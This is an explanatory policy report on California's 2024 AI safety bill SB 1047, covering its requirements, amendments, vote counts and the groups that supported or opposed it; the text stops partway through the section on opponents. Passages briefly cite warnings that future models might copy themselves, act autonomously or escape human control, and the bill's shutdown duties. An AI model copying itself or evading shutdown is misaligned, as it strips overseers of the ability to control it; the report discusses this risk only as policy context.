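# Who supported and who opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024

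## What was SB 1047, and how do groups take a position on a California bill?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. One claim is that groups concerned with AI ethics, civil rights and privacy contributed to the veto by opposing the bill or saying nothing. Testing that claim requires knowing what the bill contained, who took which side, and when.

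### What the bill required

The duties fell on developers of "covered models", which in the main case meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, put the first figure at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model at the time. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further, became responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer stayed responsible, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) explained in *Guide to SB 1047*.

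That rule mattered most to companies releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The Assembly committee's staff doubted that a developer could vouch for a model after strangers had done so much further training on it. OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the staff estimated at about 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures that may be unreliable.

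Developers had to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered casualties or damage on that scale from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The crime had to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or be the soliciting or abetting of such a crime, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Other harms of comparable gravity also counted.

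According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would have required a developer to have security against theft and misuse, the ability to shut the model down promptly, and a written safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to name the tests the developer would run for dangerous abilities and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, noted that senior staff had to be responsible for compliance and that the developer had to publish the protocol. The developer also had to keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model remained available plus five years, and show it to the Attorney General on request, according to the digest reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

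"Full shutdown" meant halting the training, the model itself and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The Assembly committee's staff addressed this point carefully because open-source developers had feared they would have to build a kill switch that could not be removed into anything they released.

Once a model was trained, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety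 incident. Employees who reasonably believed their company was breaking the law could tell the Attorney General, and the company could not stop them or retaliate.

The bill put the Attorney General in charge of enforcement. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) put the maximum civil penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that is $10 million, then $30 million. Mowshowitz read the bill as allowing fines only if a developer's failure to take reasonable care had caused or materially enabled critical harm. Otherwise, the Attorney General could only ask a court to order the developer to comply. The bill did not require developers to get a licence before training or releasing a model.

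The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. And it would have had the state plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups that could not afford to rent such capacity. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, praised CalCompute although it opposed the bill.

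### From the spring version to the version that passed

Much of the argument about SB 1047 concerned provisions that the final version no longer contained. The left-hand column below shows the 20 March text as the Senate Judiciary Committee described it in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for the bill's first hearing.

| | Version of 20 March 2024 | Version that passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
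| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance; no cost test | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; also large fine-tuning jobs above $10 million |
| Main duty | Before training, "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capabilities, or apply safeguards | Take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Oversight body | New Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | No Division; a Board of Frontier Models within the existing Government Operations Agency |
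| False statements to the state | Penalty of perjury | Civil penalties only |
| Audits | As appropriate | Every year from 2026, by an outside auditor |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of development cost, excluding labour | 10% of the cost of training compute |

The main duty changed more than once. Under the March text, a developer could avoid most obligations by certifying, before training, that the model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. Assembly privacy committee staff agreed that the exemption was confusing, and also thought it made little sense to exempt some of the largest models entirely. The committee removed the exemption in June, so every covered model needed a protocol.

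The wording of the bill's standard softened in steps. A marked-up text on LegiPlex shows that the June version replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance". In August that became "reasonable care", which brought the bill close to ordinary negligence law. California already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and supporters argued that AI developers had that duty with or without SB 1047. Critics replied that the phrase still required too much confidence about what strangers might do with a model.

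Wiener accepted the August amendments after advice from industry. The amendments also dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, moving some of its work to the Government Operations Agency, and replaced the criminal penalty for perjury with civil penalties. Ari Kagan, cofounder of the AI toolmaker Momentum, thought that losing the Division weakened the bill but still wanted it to pass, according to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*. Because of the amendments, groups that took a position in April or June were responding to a noticeably different bill, and their objections may concern clauses that the legislature later deleted.

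### The votes

The legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows that no senator voted against the bill in committee and that the full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. Seven senators did not vote, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). In the Assembly, the bill passed the privacy committee 8–0 on 18 June, the Judiciary Committee 9–1 on 2 July, and the Appropriations Committee 11–3 on 15 August. The full Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting. The Senate had to vote again because the Assembly had amended the text, and it approved the amended bill 30–9 on 29 August. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September. In his veto message, he objected chiefly that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

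The official Assembly vote was 48–16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), but other sources give different figures. LAist reported 41–9 on the day, and Senator Scott Wiener's office gave 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The 41–9 count is most likely lower because Assembly members may add or change votes until the day's session ends, as long as the outcome stands (Micheli, *Vote Changes in the California Legislature*, 2022). Members do this routinely, and an Associated Press review published by CBS News found more than 5,000 such changes in a single year. Forty-one is also the bare majority of the Assembly's 80 seats, which would fit a count taken as soon as the bill had enough votes to pass.

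The 49–15 figure is harder to explain. Its total matches the official one, so one member changing an aye to a no would explain the difference. But the *Journal* records no such change for SB 1047, though it does record one for another bill that day. The figure may just be a mistake. Wiener's office also reported the Senate's final tally one vote short, as 29–9, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

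### How a group takes a position

An organisation takes a formal position on a California bill by sending a letter to the committee due to hear it. Committee staff then list the organisation in their analysis, the report they write for legislators before a hearing or floor vote. The organisation can register unconditional support or opposition, or one of two conditional positions. "Support if amended" means it will support the bill only if the author makes stated changes, and "oppose unless amended" means it will drop its opposition on similar terms. The privacy committee's June analysis listed 39 names in support, 19 in opposition and two in each conditional category.

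Groups can also speak at hearings, though they get little time. At the June hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed two witnesses a side and two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Everyone else could give only a name, an affiliation and a position.

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that helps write the bill and campaigns for it, while the legislator who carries the bill is its author. Websites that track legislation often call the legislator the sponsor, which causes confusion. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

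The lists are the best evidence of each group's position on a given date, but they give one line each to a group that lobbied for months and a group that only signed someone else's letter. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, and in the June list it appears among names such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. The list doesn't show how much any of them cared about frontier AI, so counting names is a poor way to measure the strength of either side.

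Absences from the lists are even harder to interpret. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis in April listed 41 supporters. Five of them were missing from the Assembly's list in June, including the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, and a council of ironworkers' unions. They may have become less supportive of the bill, or they may not have written again when it moved to the Assembly. A group that never appears could have privately opposed the bill, been short of staff, or been busy with other bills. The lists also leave out what happened outside the committees, including open letters, newspaper articles, private calls, and the letters that groups sent to Newsom in September, after the last hearing.

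The names should also be kept separate from the analysis around them, because the committee staff who write it may have their own views. The Assembly privacy committee's staff called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous" and thought them the least that Californians should expect of the industry. This is evidence of the committee's opinion, but not of how widely others shared it.

### AI safety groups and ethics-aligned groups

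Many of the organisations in this dispute are either AI safety groups or ethics-aligned groups. AI safety groups are mainly concerned with catastrophic harm from very capable systems, such as mass-casualty weapons or humans losing control of the technology. Ethics-aligned groups are mainly concerned with harm that AI does now, through discrimination, surveillance, loss of privacy, abuse of workers or the concentration of corporate power. The Assembly privacy committee's staff quoted both kinds of group. They cited a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the principles of TechEquity, an advocacy group that wants people to have a say over the technology that decides their access to jobs, housing and healthcare.

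SB 1047 was clearly written for the first set of worries. A biased hiring tool or an intrusive camera network would ordinarily fall far short of its definition of critical harm. Another bill that session, Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930, dealt with automated decisions about individuals and would have required companies to assess their tools for making such decisions. An ethics-aligned group with limited staff had an obvious reason to focus on AB 2930, whatever it thought of SB 1047.

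These categories are rough, and some groups fit both. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored a bill about catastrophic harm, but in its letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee it focused on the control that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have over cloud computing and large models. The Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 had called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, warned the same committee that private donations to CalCompute could give large technology companies influence over a public project.

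## Who sponsored the bill, and who backed it first?

The New York Times traced SB 1047 to a series of "A.I. salons" that Wiener attended in 2023 in San Francisco, the city he represents, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author sympathises with the AI safety movement. Young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers met there to discuss the future of the technology. The blog's author also writes that his former girlfriend was asked to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out her pitch in the car on the way, and a few months later she heard that the senator had been thinking hard about how he could help. The rest of the blog's account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill. The account is partisan, though fairly candid about what each group wanted.

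Wiener first put the idea in a bill in 2023 with SB 294, an intent bill, which announces what a legislator means to do and imposes no duties. It never became an AI law. California legislators can replace a bill's whole text and keep its number, and by 2 July 2024 the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2024) listed SB 294 as a bill about independent medical review in health coverage.

When Wiener presented SB 1047 to the Assembly privacy committee in June 2024, the first of the two purposes he named was to support competition and innovation in AI, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. In his written statement, he cited the last decade's lesson about letting a new technology grow unchecked, apparently meaning social media. He told senators that the bill's duties copied what leading developers already did, and that the vast majority of AI startups would have no new duties.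 He introduced a bill about mass casualties as a competition measure partly because its three sponsors wanted different things.

### What each sponsor wanted

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the sponsor most concerned with catastrophe. It is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit founded by Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who also advises Elon Musk's company xAI on safety. The fund's letter appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the April hearing. In the letter, the fund cited new demonstrations of AI agents that could write code and take hundreds of actions without human oversight. It also cited METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR had said it was no longer obvious that systems more capable than Claude and GPT-4 would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic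 harm.

That is an argument for testing future models, whether or not any existing model is dangerous. Wiener's office conceded to the Assembly Judiciary Committee that current models, all believed to fall below the bill's computing threshold, could not cause the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent. Supporters were asking legislators to act on a forecast about future models, and anyone who doubted that forecast had little reason to want the bill.

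Economic Security California Action, which the committees listed as Economic Security Project Action, is a progressive nonprofit that wants the benefits of AI shared widely. It worried that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled cloud computing and large models and also owned businesses that supplied or used both. Such a company can charge a favoured partner less than it charges an independent startup. The spring version of the bill therefore required developers selling access to covered models, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish uniform prices. It also barred them from unlawful discrimination or anticompetitive conduct in setting prices or granting access. Cluster operators could still give discounts to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers.

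CalCompute, the bill's public computing cluster, was also this sponsor's idea, according to Astral Codex Ten. The blog says "someone made some kind of deal" to combine the sponsor's wish list with the safety movement's, but doesn't say who made it or when. The bill does read like the product of a deal, since the risk rules and the computing cluster have little to do with each other and could have been separate bills.

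The plan for the cluster became less concrete as the bill advanced. At first, the Department of Technology was to create it with the help of consultants. The department estimated that this would cost about $7.5 million in the first year, including $6 million for the consultants, and about $7.4 million in each later year. By late August, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a more modest plan, in which a consortium would draw up a framework for the cluster only if the legislature set aside money for it.

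The third sponsor, Encode Justice, was a youth organisation founded by teenagers. It started in 2020 by campaigning against Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. The group feared that the algorithms would be biased against Black and Latino defendants. It thus began with the concerns of ethics-aligned groups and took up catastrophic risk later.

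But its letter on SB 1047 was almost entirely about safety. It asked for testing before release, strong cybersecurity, limits on any dangerous abilities that testing revealed, and monitoring after release, with shutdown if necessary. It also assured senators that the bill would not burden small startups or ordinary business users.

### How the young organisers campaigned

Astral Codex Ten repeats a description of Encode Justice as a movement that had grown in four years to a thousand young people across every inhabited continent. The number who worked on SB 1047 in California must have been smaller, and even a thousand members is not many for an organisation trying to influence a state of nearly 40 million people.

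Formal hearings gave volunteers little chance to make their case. The Assembly Judiciary Committee limited testimony on 2 July as tightly as the privacy committee had in June, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Encode Justice had more success recruiting people better known than its own members. Astral Codex Ten quotes Dean Ball, a policy writer critical of the bill, as saying that the group signed up more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA late in the campaign. Ball complained that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk and that some dismissed it. Even if he was right, recruiting them brought the bill public attention that a letter from safety researchers was unlikely to attract.

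### Who was on the lists

Committee staff and the Senate's floor analysts published lists of supporters at several stages. The table below sorts the organisations on four of those lists by main activity. It includes the sponsors, with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund counted as a safety organisation, Encode Justice as a youth group and Economic Security California Action as a progressive group.

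| Type of supporter | 2 April, Senate Judiciary | 18 June, Assembly Privacy | 2 July, Assembly Judiciary | 28 August, Senate floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and AI governance organisations | 15 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Student and youth groups | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Companies and investors | 16 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Labour | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Community, consumer and progressive groups | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
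| Other or unclear | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **41** | **39** | **47** | **43** |

Safety organisations, in the first row, include companies whose main business is reducing AI risk, such as Gladstone AI, a consultancy on AI and national security. The last row holds names that reveal too little to classify, such as Denizen and Paper Farms, and a few that fit nowhere else, such as Chapman University. The July total leaves out one unnamed individual and counts Panoplia Laboratories once, although staff printed it under two spellings. Some of the sorting is debatable. For example, AE Studio is a software company that also does safety research. Moving a few such names would change a row's count by two or three.

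In April, safety organisations and companies made up 31 of the 41 names on the list. The safety organisations included Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which trains new researchers. Most of the companies were small. They included Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, and Fathom Radiant, which was developing computer hardware, along with investors such as Mythos Ventures. Several had no obvious connection to frontier models, including White Space Marketing Group, which stayed on the list throughout.

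Many of these supporters seem to have signed joint letters, so the count probably overstates how many had worked on the bill independently. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes a letter from "a coalition of labs, startups, and other entities". Staff named only one signatory, The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. The coalition argued that SB 1047 built on executive orders from President Biden and Governor Newsom, and on promises AI companies had made to the White House. This was a sensible argument to make to a Democratic legislature and to Newsom, who would have to sign the bill.

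The early supporters also had little electoral influence in California. The two student groups besides Encode Justice were in Massachusetts, at Harvard and MIT. The state council of ironworkers' unions and Indivisible CA StateStrong, a network of progressive activists, had members who could call their own legislators, but most of the safety organisations and startups had only small staffs. Senate Judiciary staff wrote in April that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported the bill, but their list included only one labour organisation, the ironworkers.

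The coalition broadened in June and July. The California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the Latino Community Foundation first appeared on the privacy committee's list on 18 June. Consumer Watchdog and TechEquity first appeared two weeks later, on the Assembly Judiciary Committee's list. At least one clearly ethics-aligned group had therefore registered its full support by the start of July.

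The economic parts of the bill mattered a great deal to the Latino Community Foundation. In the passage of its letter that the Assembly Judiciary Committee printed, the foundation praised CalCompute and the rules on fair pricing. It warned that a few powerful corporations were tightening their hold on technology, and that Latino-led nonprofits and small businesses could be left behind without fair access to AI. The passage mentioned safety only briefly, and did not mention bioweapons or runaway systems. The economic provisions, which were Economic Security California Action's part of the bill, evidently brought in support that a bill about catastrophe alone might not have won.

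### Why the ironworkers disappeared and came back

A group's absence from one list doesn't necessarily mean it had withdrawn its support. The ironworkers' state council was one of the five April supporters missing from the June list, but it was back on the Assembly Judiciary Committee's list two weeks later and stayed on the Senate's lists in August and October.

The four other names missing in June were the Future of Life Institute, the Foresight Institute, ForHumanity and the AI company Imbue. They were also back in July. The five organisations had probably not sent the privacy committee a new letter in time, or its staff left them out, because such different groups are unlikely to have all dropped the bill and then changed their minds within the same fortnight.

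SEIU California seems to have had the same problem in reverse. It was on both Assembly lists but not on the Senate's August list. Consumer Watchdog, TechEquity, Chapman University and the startup Encultured AI were also missing from the August list, which has the 41 names from April plus the Latino Community Foundation and the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce. Senate staff had apparently added to their April list without copying names from the Assembly's, so SEIU's absence is poor evidence that it had changed its position.

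The Los Angeles chamber's listing as a supporter is probably a mistake. The Senate listed it under both support and opposition, and the accompanying analysis singled it out as a supporter. The Assembly Judiciary Committee had listed it only as an opponent.

Because of these gaps, the fall from 47 names in July to 43 in August doesn't show that the bill was losing support. The July list is the most complete of the four and contains every supporter on the other three except the chamber, but it is still not a full count of the bill's backers. In October, after the veto, Senate staff reprinted the same 43 names, which did not include SAG-AFTRA, although the union had written to Newsom in support.

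### Was it the work of effective altruist donors?

Opponents said the bill was the work of donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the gravest dangers facing humanity. The charge had some basis. Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, had given the Center for AI Safety millions of dollars, and a good part of the April list came from the same circles. Astral Codex Ten, whose author belongs to those circles, describes the safety movement's wish list as "ours".

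Critics also said that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest because he owned shares in an AI company. He responded by giving away AI company equity worth about $20 million, according to the blog. This was a strong response to the claim that he stood to profit from the bill, but it did not address the claim about donors, since the Center for AI Safety would have had the same funders whatever shares its director owned.

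The rest of the coalition is the better answer to that claim. The claim fits much of the bill's early support and probably most of its safety rules, but it leaves out Economic Security California Action, the sponsor that supplied the bill's economic half. Astral Codex Ten jokes that the group "isn't part of our conspiracy", and the bill's contents support this, since donors worried about human extinction had no obvious need for published cloud prices or a public computing cluster. Effective altruist money also doesn't explain why ironworkers supported the bill in April, or why SEIU and the Latino Community Foundation did in June.

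Some on the left had long suspected almost the opposite, that people who warned of AI catastrophe were helping technology companies by exaggerating how powerful their products were. The blog's author had dismissed this as an insult. After the fight over SB 1047, he wondered whether critics had sincerely believed it, and whether that belief had been the real barrier to working together. He thought that seeing the safety movement oppose large technology companies had begun to change their minds, citing friendly coverage in two socialist magazines, *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*. Two magazines are thin evidence of a wider change, and he was writing after Newsom had vetoed the bill.

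## Why did unions, actors and women's groups join the campaign?

Much of SB 1047's support from outside the technology world came in September 2024, after the bill had passed and while Newsom was deciding whether to sign it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA called for support on X on 10 September. Its letter to Newsom appeared the next day in The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024), along with letters from the National Organization for Women (NOW), the largest feminist organisation in the United States, and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women in California. A parents' group, ParentsTogether Action (2024), wrote to Newsom on 17 September.

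None of these four groups was on the committees' lists of supporters, and by September the legislature could no longer amend the bill. The ironworkers' state council, SEIU California and the Latino Community Foundation had registered their support between April and June, while the text was still changing.

The roles of the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) and the California Federation of Labor Unions are less clear. On the day of the veto, the bill's three sponsors named both as supporters in their press release *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), but gave no date, document or reason for either. Neither was on the committees' lists. The sponsors probably didn't invent the endorsements, because the unions could easily have denied them. But they used the word "coalition" loosely, counting the California legislature and 77% of the state's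 voters as part of it in the same sentence.

The table below gives the earliest known act of each group.

| Group | Date in 2024 | Act | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironworkers' state council | By 2 April | Registered support | None quoted by committee staff |
| SEIU California | By 18 June | Registered support | None quoted in the June analysis |
| Latino Community Foundation | By 18 June | Registered support | Fair access to AI for Latino-led nonprofits and small businesses |
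| SAG-AFTRA | 10–11 September | Post on X, letter to Newsom | AI already harms performers, and the public needs protection from disasters |
| NOW | By 11 September | Letter to Newsom | Experts warn of dangers that would fall hardest on vulnerable groups, including women |
| Fund Her | By 11 September | Letter to Newsom | Safety rules must come before AI that thinks independently |
| ParentsTogether Action | 17 September | Letter to Newsom | A rare chance to act before a new technology harms children |
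| UFCW | By 29 September | Named by the sponsors | None given |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | By 29 September | Named by the sponsors | None given |

The two unions that joined early left little explanation of why. The California Assembly analysis of 18 June quotes nothing from SEIU California, which may have cared about catastrophic risk, corporate power or its members' jobs. The federation's later demands were about work. The California State Senate's *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial intelligence* describes an appeal in which the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, and other union leaders asked Newsom to protect workers from AI that could replace or monitor them.

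Among the September groups, SAG-AFTRA had about 160,000 members, NOW had about 500,000, and ParentsTogether Action said it represented more than 3 million families. But these are national figures, and most members probably did nothing about SB 1047. The sponsors counted just over 4,000 calls to the governor's office from all supporters in September.

### What the letters argued

SAG-AFTRA told Newsom that the bill would require developers to test for, and guard against, disasters such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or the making of a bioweapon. It also described harms its members had already suffered from AI, including deepfake pornography made without their consent and the theft of their likenesses. It wrote that policymakers "have a responsibility to step in and protect our members and the public" and called SB 1047 "a measured first step".

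The bill would have done almost nothing about deepfakes or stolen likenesses, which fall far short of critical harm. The union seems to have argued by analogy that, because performers had watched companies release AI products without dealing with the harm first, the public shouldn't rely on the same companies to be careful with more dangerous systems. That is a fair reason to distrust voluntary promises, but it isn't evidence that a model could help somebody make a bioweapon, and actors have no special knowledge of that question.

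NOW got involved because it was worried about what unregulated AI could do to women, its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge. She relied on AI experts' warnings, writing that the dangers they described "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". She also praised Newsom's record on reproductive rights, equal pay and paid family leave, and reminded him that women had voted for him partly because of it. Nunes and NOW had already supported bans on nonconsensual deepfakes.

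Her claim about vulnerable groups is plausible, since people with less money and power often suffer more in a disaster and recover more slowly. But it would apply to almost any disaster. It gives a women's organisation a reason to care about catastrophic AI risk if the risk is real, but experts still have to show that it is.

Fund Her's concerns were closest to those of the AI safety groups. It warned Newsom about a race to build "the first independent thinking AI", after which it would be too late to impose safety rules. Neither SAG-AFTRA nor NOW emphasised this fear of losing control of the technology.

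Both women's groups and ParentsTogether Action compared AI with social media. The parents' group complained that families were "always playing catch up" on gun violence and social media, and said SB 1047 offered a rare chance to get ahead of a threat. It also praised the bill's protection for whistleblowers and its public investment in AI infrastructure through CalCompute. Wiener had drawn a similar lesson from the previous decade in his statement on the bill.

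The comparison probably made the bill easier to support for groups that had never worked on bioweapons or cyberattacks. Without assessing a forecast about future models in detail, they could believe that lawmakers had waited too long last time and would regret doing so again. Opponents could reply that this argument supported regulating AI early in some way but didn't show whether SB 1047 regulated the right things.

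### SAG-AFTRA's own bills

SAG-AFTRA had put far more work into two other bills, AB 2602 and AB 1836, which dealt with digital replicas, or computer-made copies of a person's voice or likeness. AB 2602 restricts contracts that let a company use a replica of a performer instead of the performer's own work. Whether such a term is allowed depends on how specifically the contract describes the intended uses and whether the performer had a lawyer or a union. AB 1836 requires anyone who uses a replica of a dead performer to first get the estate's consent, and it removed earlier exemptions for film and television.

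These bills built on what the union had won in its 118-day strike in 2023, when AI was perhaps the hardest issue to settle. According to SAG-AFTRA, its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, lobbied the governor's office for them, and Jodi Long, the president of its Los Angeles local, testified on AB 1836 before the Senate Judiciary Committee. Newsom signed both bills at the union's headquarters on 17 September, with its leaders present.

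The union did much less for SB 1047 in the legislature, where it never registered a position. Garrison Lovely reported in The Verge that the union's list of AI legislation for 2024 contained 18 other state and federal bills, mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright (*Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, 2024). SB 1047 was clearly not the union's top priority, but it was the first AI bill outside its own industry that the union had campaigned for.

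A smaller performers' group also linked SB 1047 to a bill closer to its own work. On 19 September, NAVA (2024), which represents voice actors, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns on AI and human rights, wrote to Newsom asking him to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013. AB 2013 would make developers publish information about their training data, and voice actors had an obvious interest in knowing whether those data included their recordings. The two groups presented the bills as parts of one effort to make technology companies transparent and accountable, and said both were already the result of compromise.

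### The artists' letter

On 24 September, a week after Newsom signed the replica bills, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures published a letter urging him to sign SB 1047 as well. The signatories included Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill, Pedro Pascal, Ava DuVernay and Shonda Rhimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). By the day of the veto, the sponsors counted more than 180 artists among the bill's supporters.

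The artists thanked Newsom for the replica bills but wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone". As evidence of the danger, they cited a letter in which more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies warned that powerful models might soon make biological weapons and cyberattacks easier. They accused "billionaire opponents" of dismissing such warnings as fantasy. They also told Newsom that they had voted for him and wanted to keep believing that he would stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants".

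The actors sensibly told Newsom that they were not asking for another favour for their own industry. But they relied on AI company employees to establish the risk, so their letter gave the bill publicity and political support rather than new evidence.

Some supporters grouped different harms together when they spoke individually. In a video, Mark Ruffalo warned that AI could help terrorists, take people's jobs and produce deepfakes, according to The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024). Only the first was close to the bill's subject. The comedian Adam Conover dismissed much of the talk of a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing", but supported the bill because he thought the industry's billionaires were creating real risks and doing too little to prevent them.

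The bill's sponsors organised part of the campaign. On a web page titled *Help spread the word!*, they asked creators and influencers to post short videos, and offered them talking points and draft scripts. Encode Justice had also recruited actors. Yet a person in touch with the celebrities told Lovely that one of the signatories had written the artists' letter, and that many had read the whole bill and formed opinions on particular clauses. This source was anonymous and close to the campaign, so the claim deserves some caution. But most political campaigns suggest what their supporters might say, so the sponsors' help doesn't mean that the artists were insincere.

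### Shared cause or alliance of convenience?

Some evidence suggests these groups joined for convenience. They came late, most had other priorities, and several wrote about harms that SB 1047 would not have addressed. The Verge suggested they saw strategic value in joining the coalition. Writing to the governor in September also took little effort compared with months of negotiating over a bill's text.

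SAG-AFTRA's behaviour is the best test of this reading, because Newsom signed the replica bills, which the union wanted most, on 17 September. If the union had backed SB 1047 only to gain allies or attention for those bills, it could have stopped then. But a week later its president, Fran Drescher, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, Fisher and 12 members of its national board signed the artists' letter. The union had also taken at least a small risk by publicly backing SB 1047 while it was still waiting for Newsom to sign its own bills.

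Lovely concluded that the union's support was turning into "much more than a marriage of convenience". Its leaders do seem to have been sincere. One board member, the actor Sean Astin, sent Newsom a detailed letter of his own. Another, Jason George, who had helped negotiate the end of the strike, called performers "the canaries in the coal mine" and said he wasn't afraid of AI but wanted guardrails on it. The union had sent a witness to Sacramento for AB 1836, but by September it was too late to do the same for SB 1047, and its support could affect only Newsom's decision.

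Many of these supporters wanted to hold large technology companies to account. Nunes described SB 1047 to The Verge as part of a wider effort to do so. Astin argued that the bill was still needed because no other bill would regulate the largest language models and the computing clusters that giant companies used. The director Adam McKay asked Newsom to show that he wouldn't "cave to Big Tech".

NOW also evidently valued SB 1047 more as a check on powerful companies than for its particular safeguards. In *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, a response to the veto, Nunes complained that companies always call it government overreach when someone tries to make them legally responsible for the harm they cause. She accused Newsom of siding with an unregulated industry that manipulates what consumers see, and recalled how people had used social media as a weapon of hate against women and minorities.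 The bill had no rules about manipulating consumers or online hate, and Nunes did not mention bioweapons or attacks on infrastructure.

The AI safety groups and their new allies could therefore support the bill for different reasons. The safety groups wanted to prevent catastrophe, and large developers were the companies most likely to build the dangerous systems. NOW and many of the performers already distrusted those companies because of deepfakes, lost work or social media, and the warnings of catastrophe gave them one more reason to want rules. For some groups, concern about the present harms of AI was the main reason to support SB 1047.

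## Which companies and business groups opposed the bill, and which did not?

In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed nine trade associations that opposed SB 1047. By 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted 19 opponents. Two more groups, the software association BSA and California Life Sciences, would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it. Neither committee's list included the large technology companies or any AI developer. The best-known companies objected in their own letters, mostly between June and August.

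### How CalChamber gathered its coalition

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) organised much of the registered opposition. The June list of opponents included all nine groups from the April list and ten new ones. Of the ten, only the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group obviously represented technology companies. The others included the land title and barricade associations and an alliance of fuel and convenience businesses.

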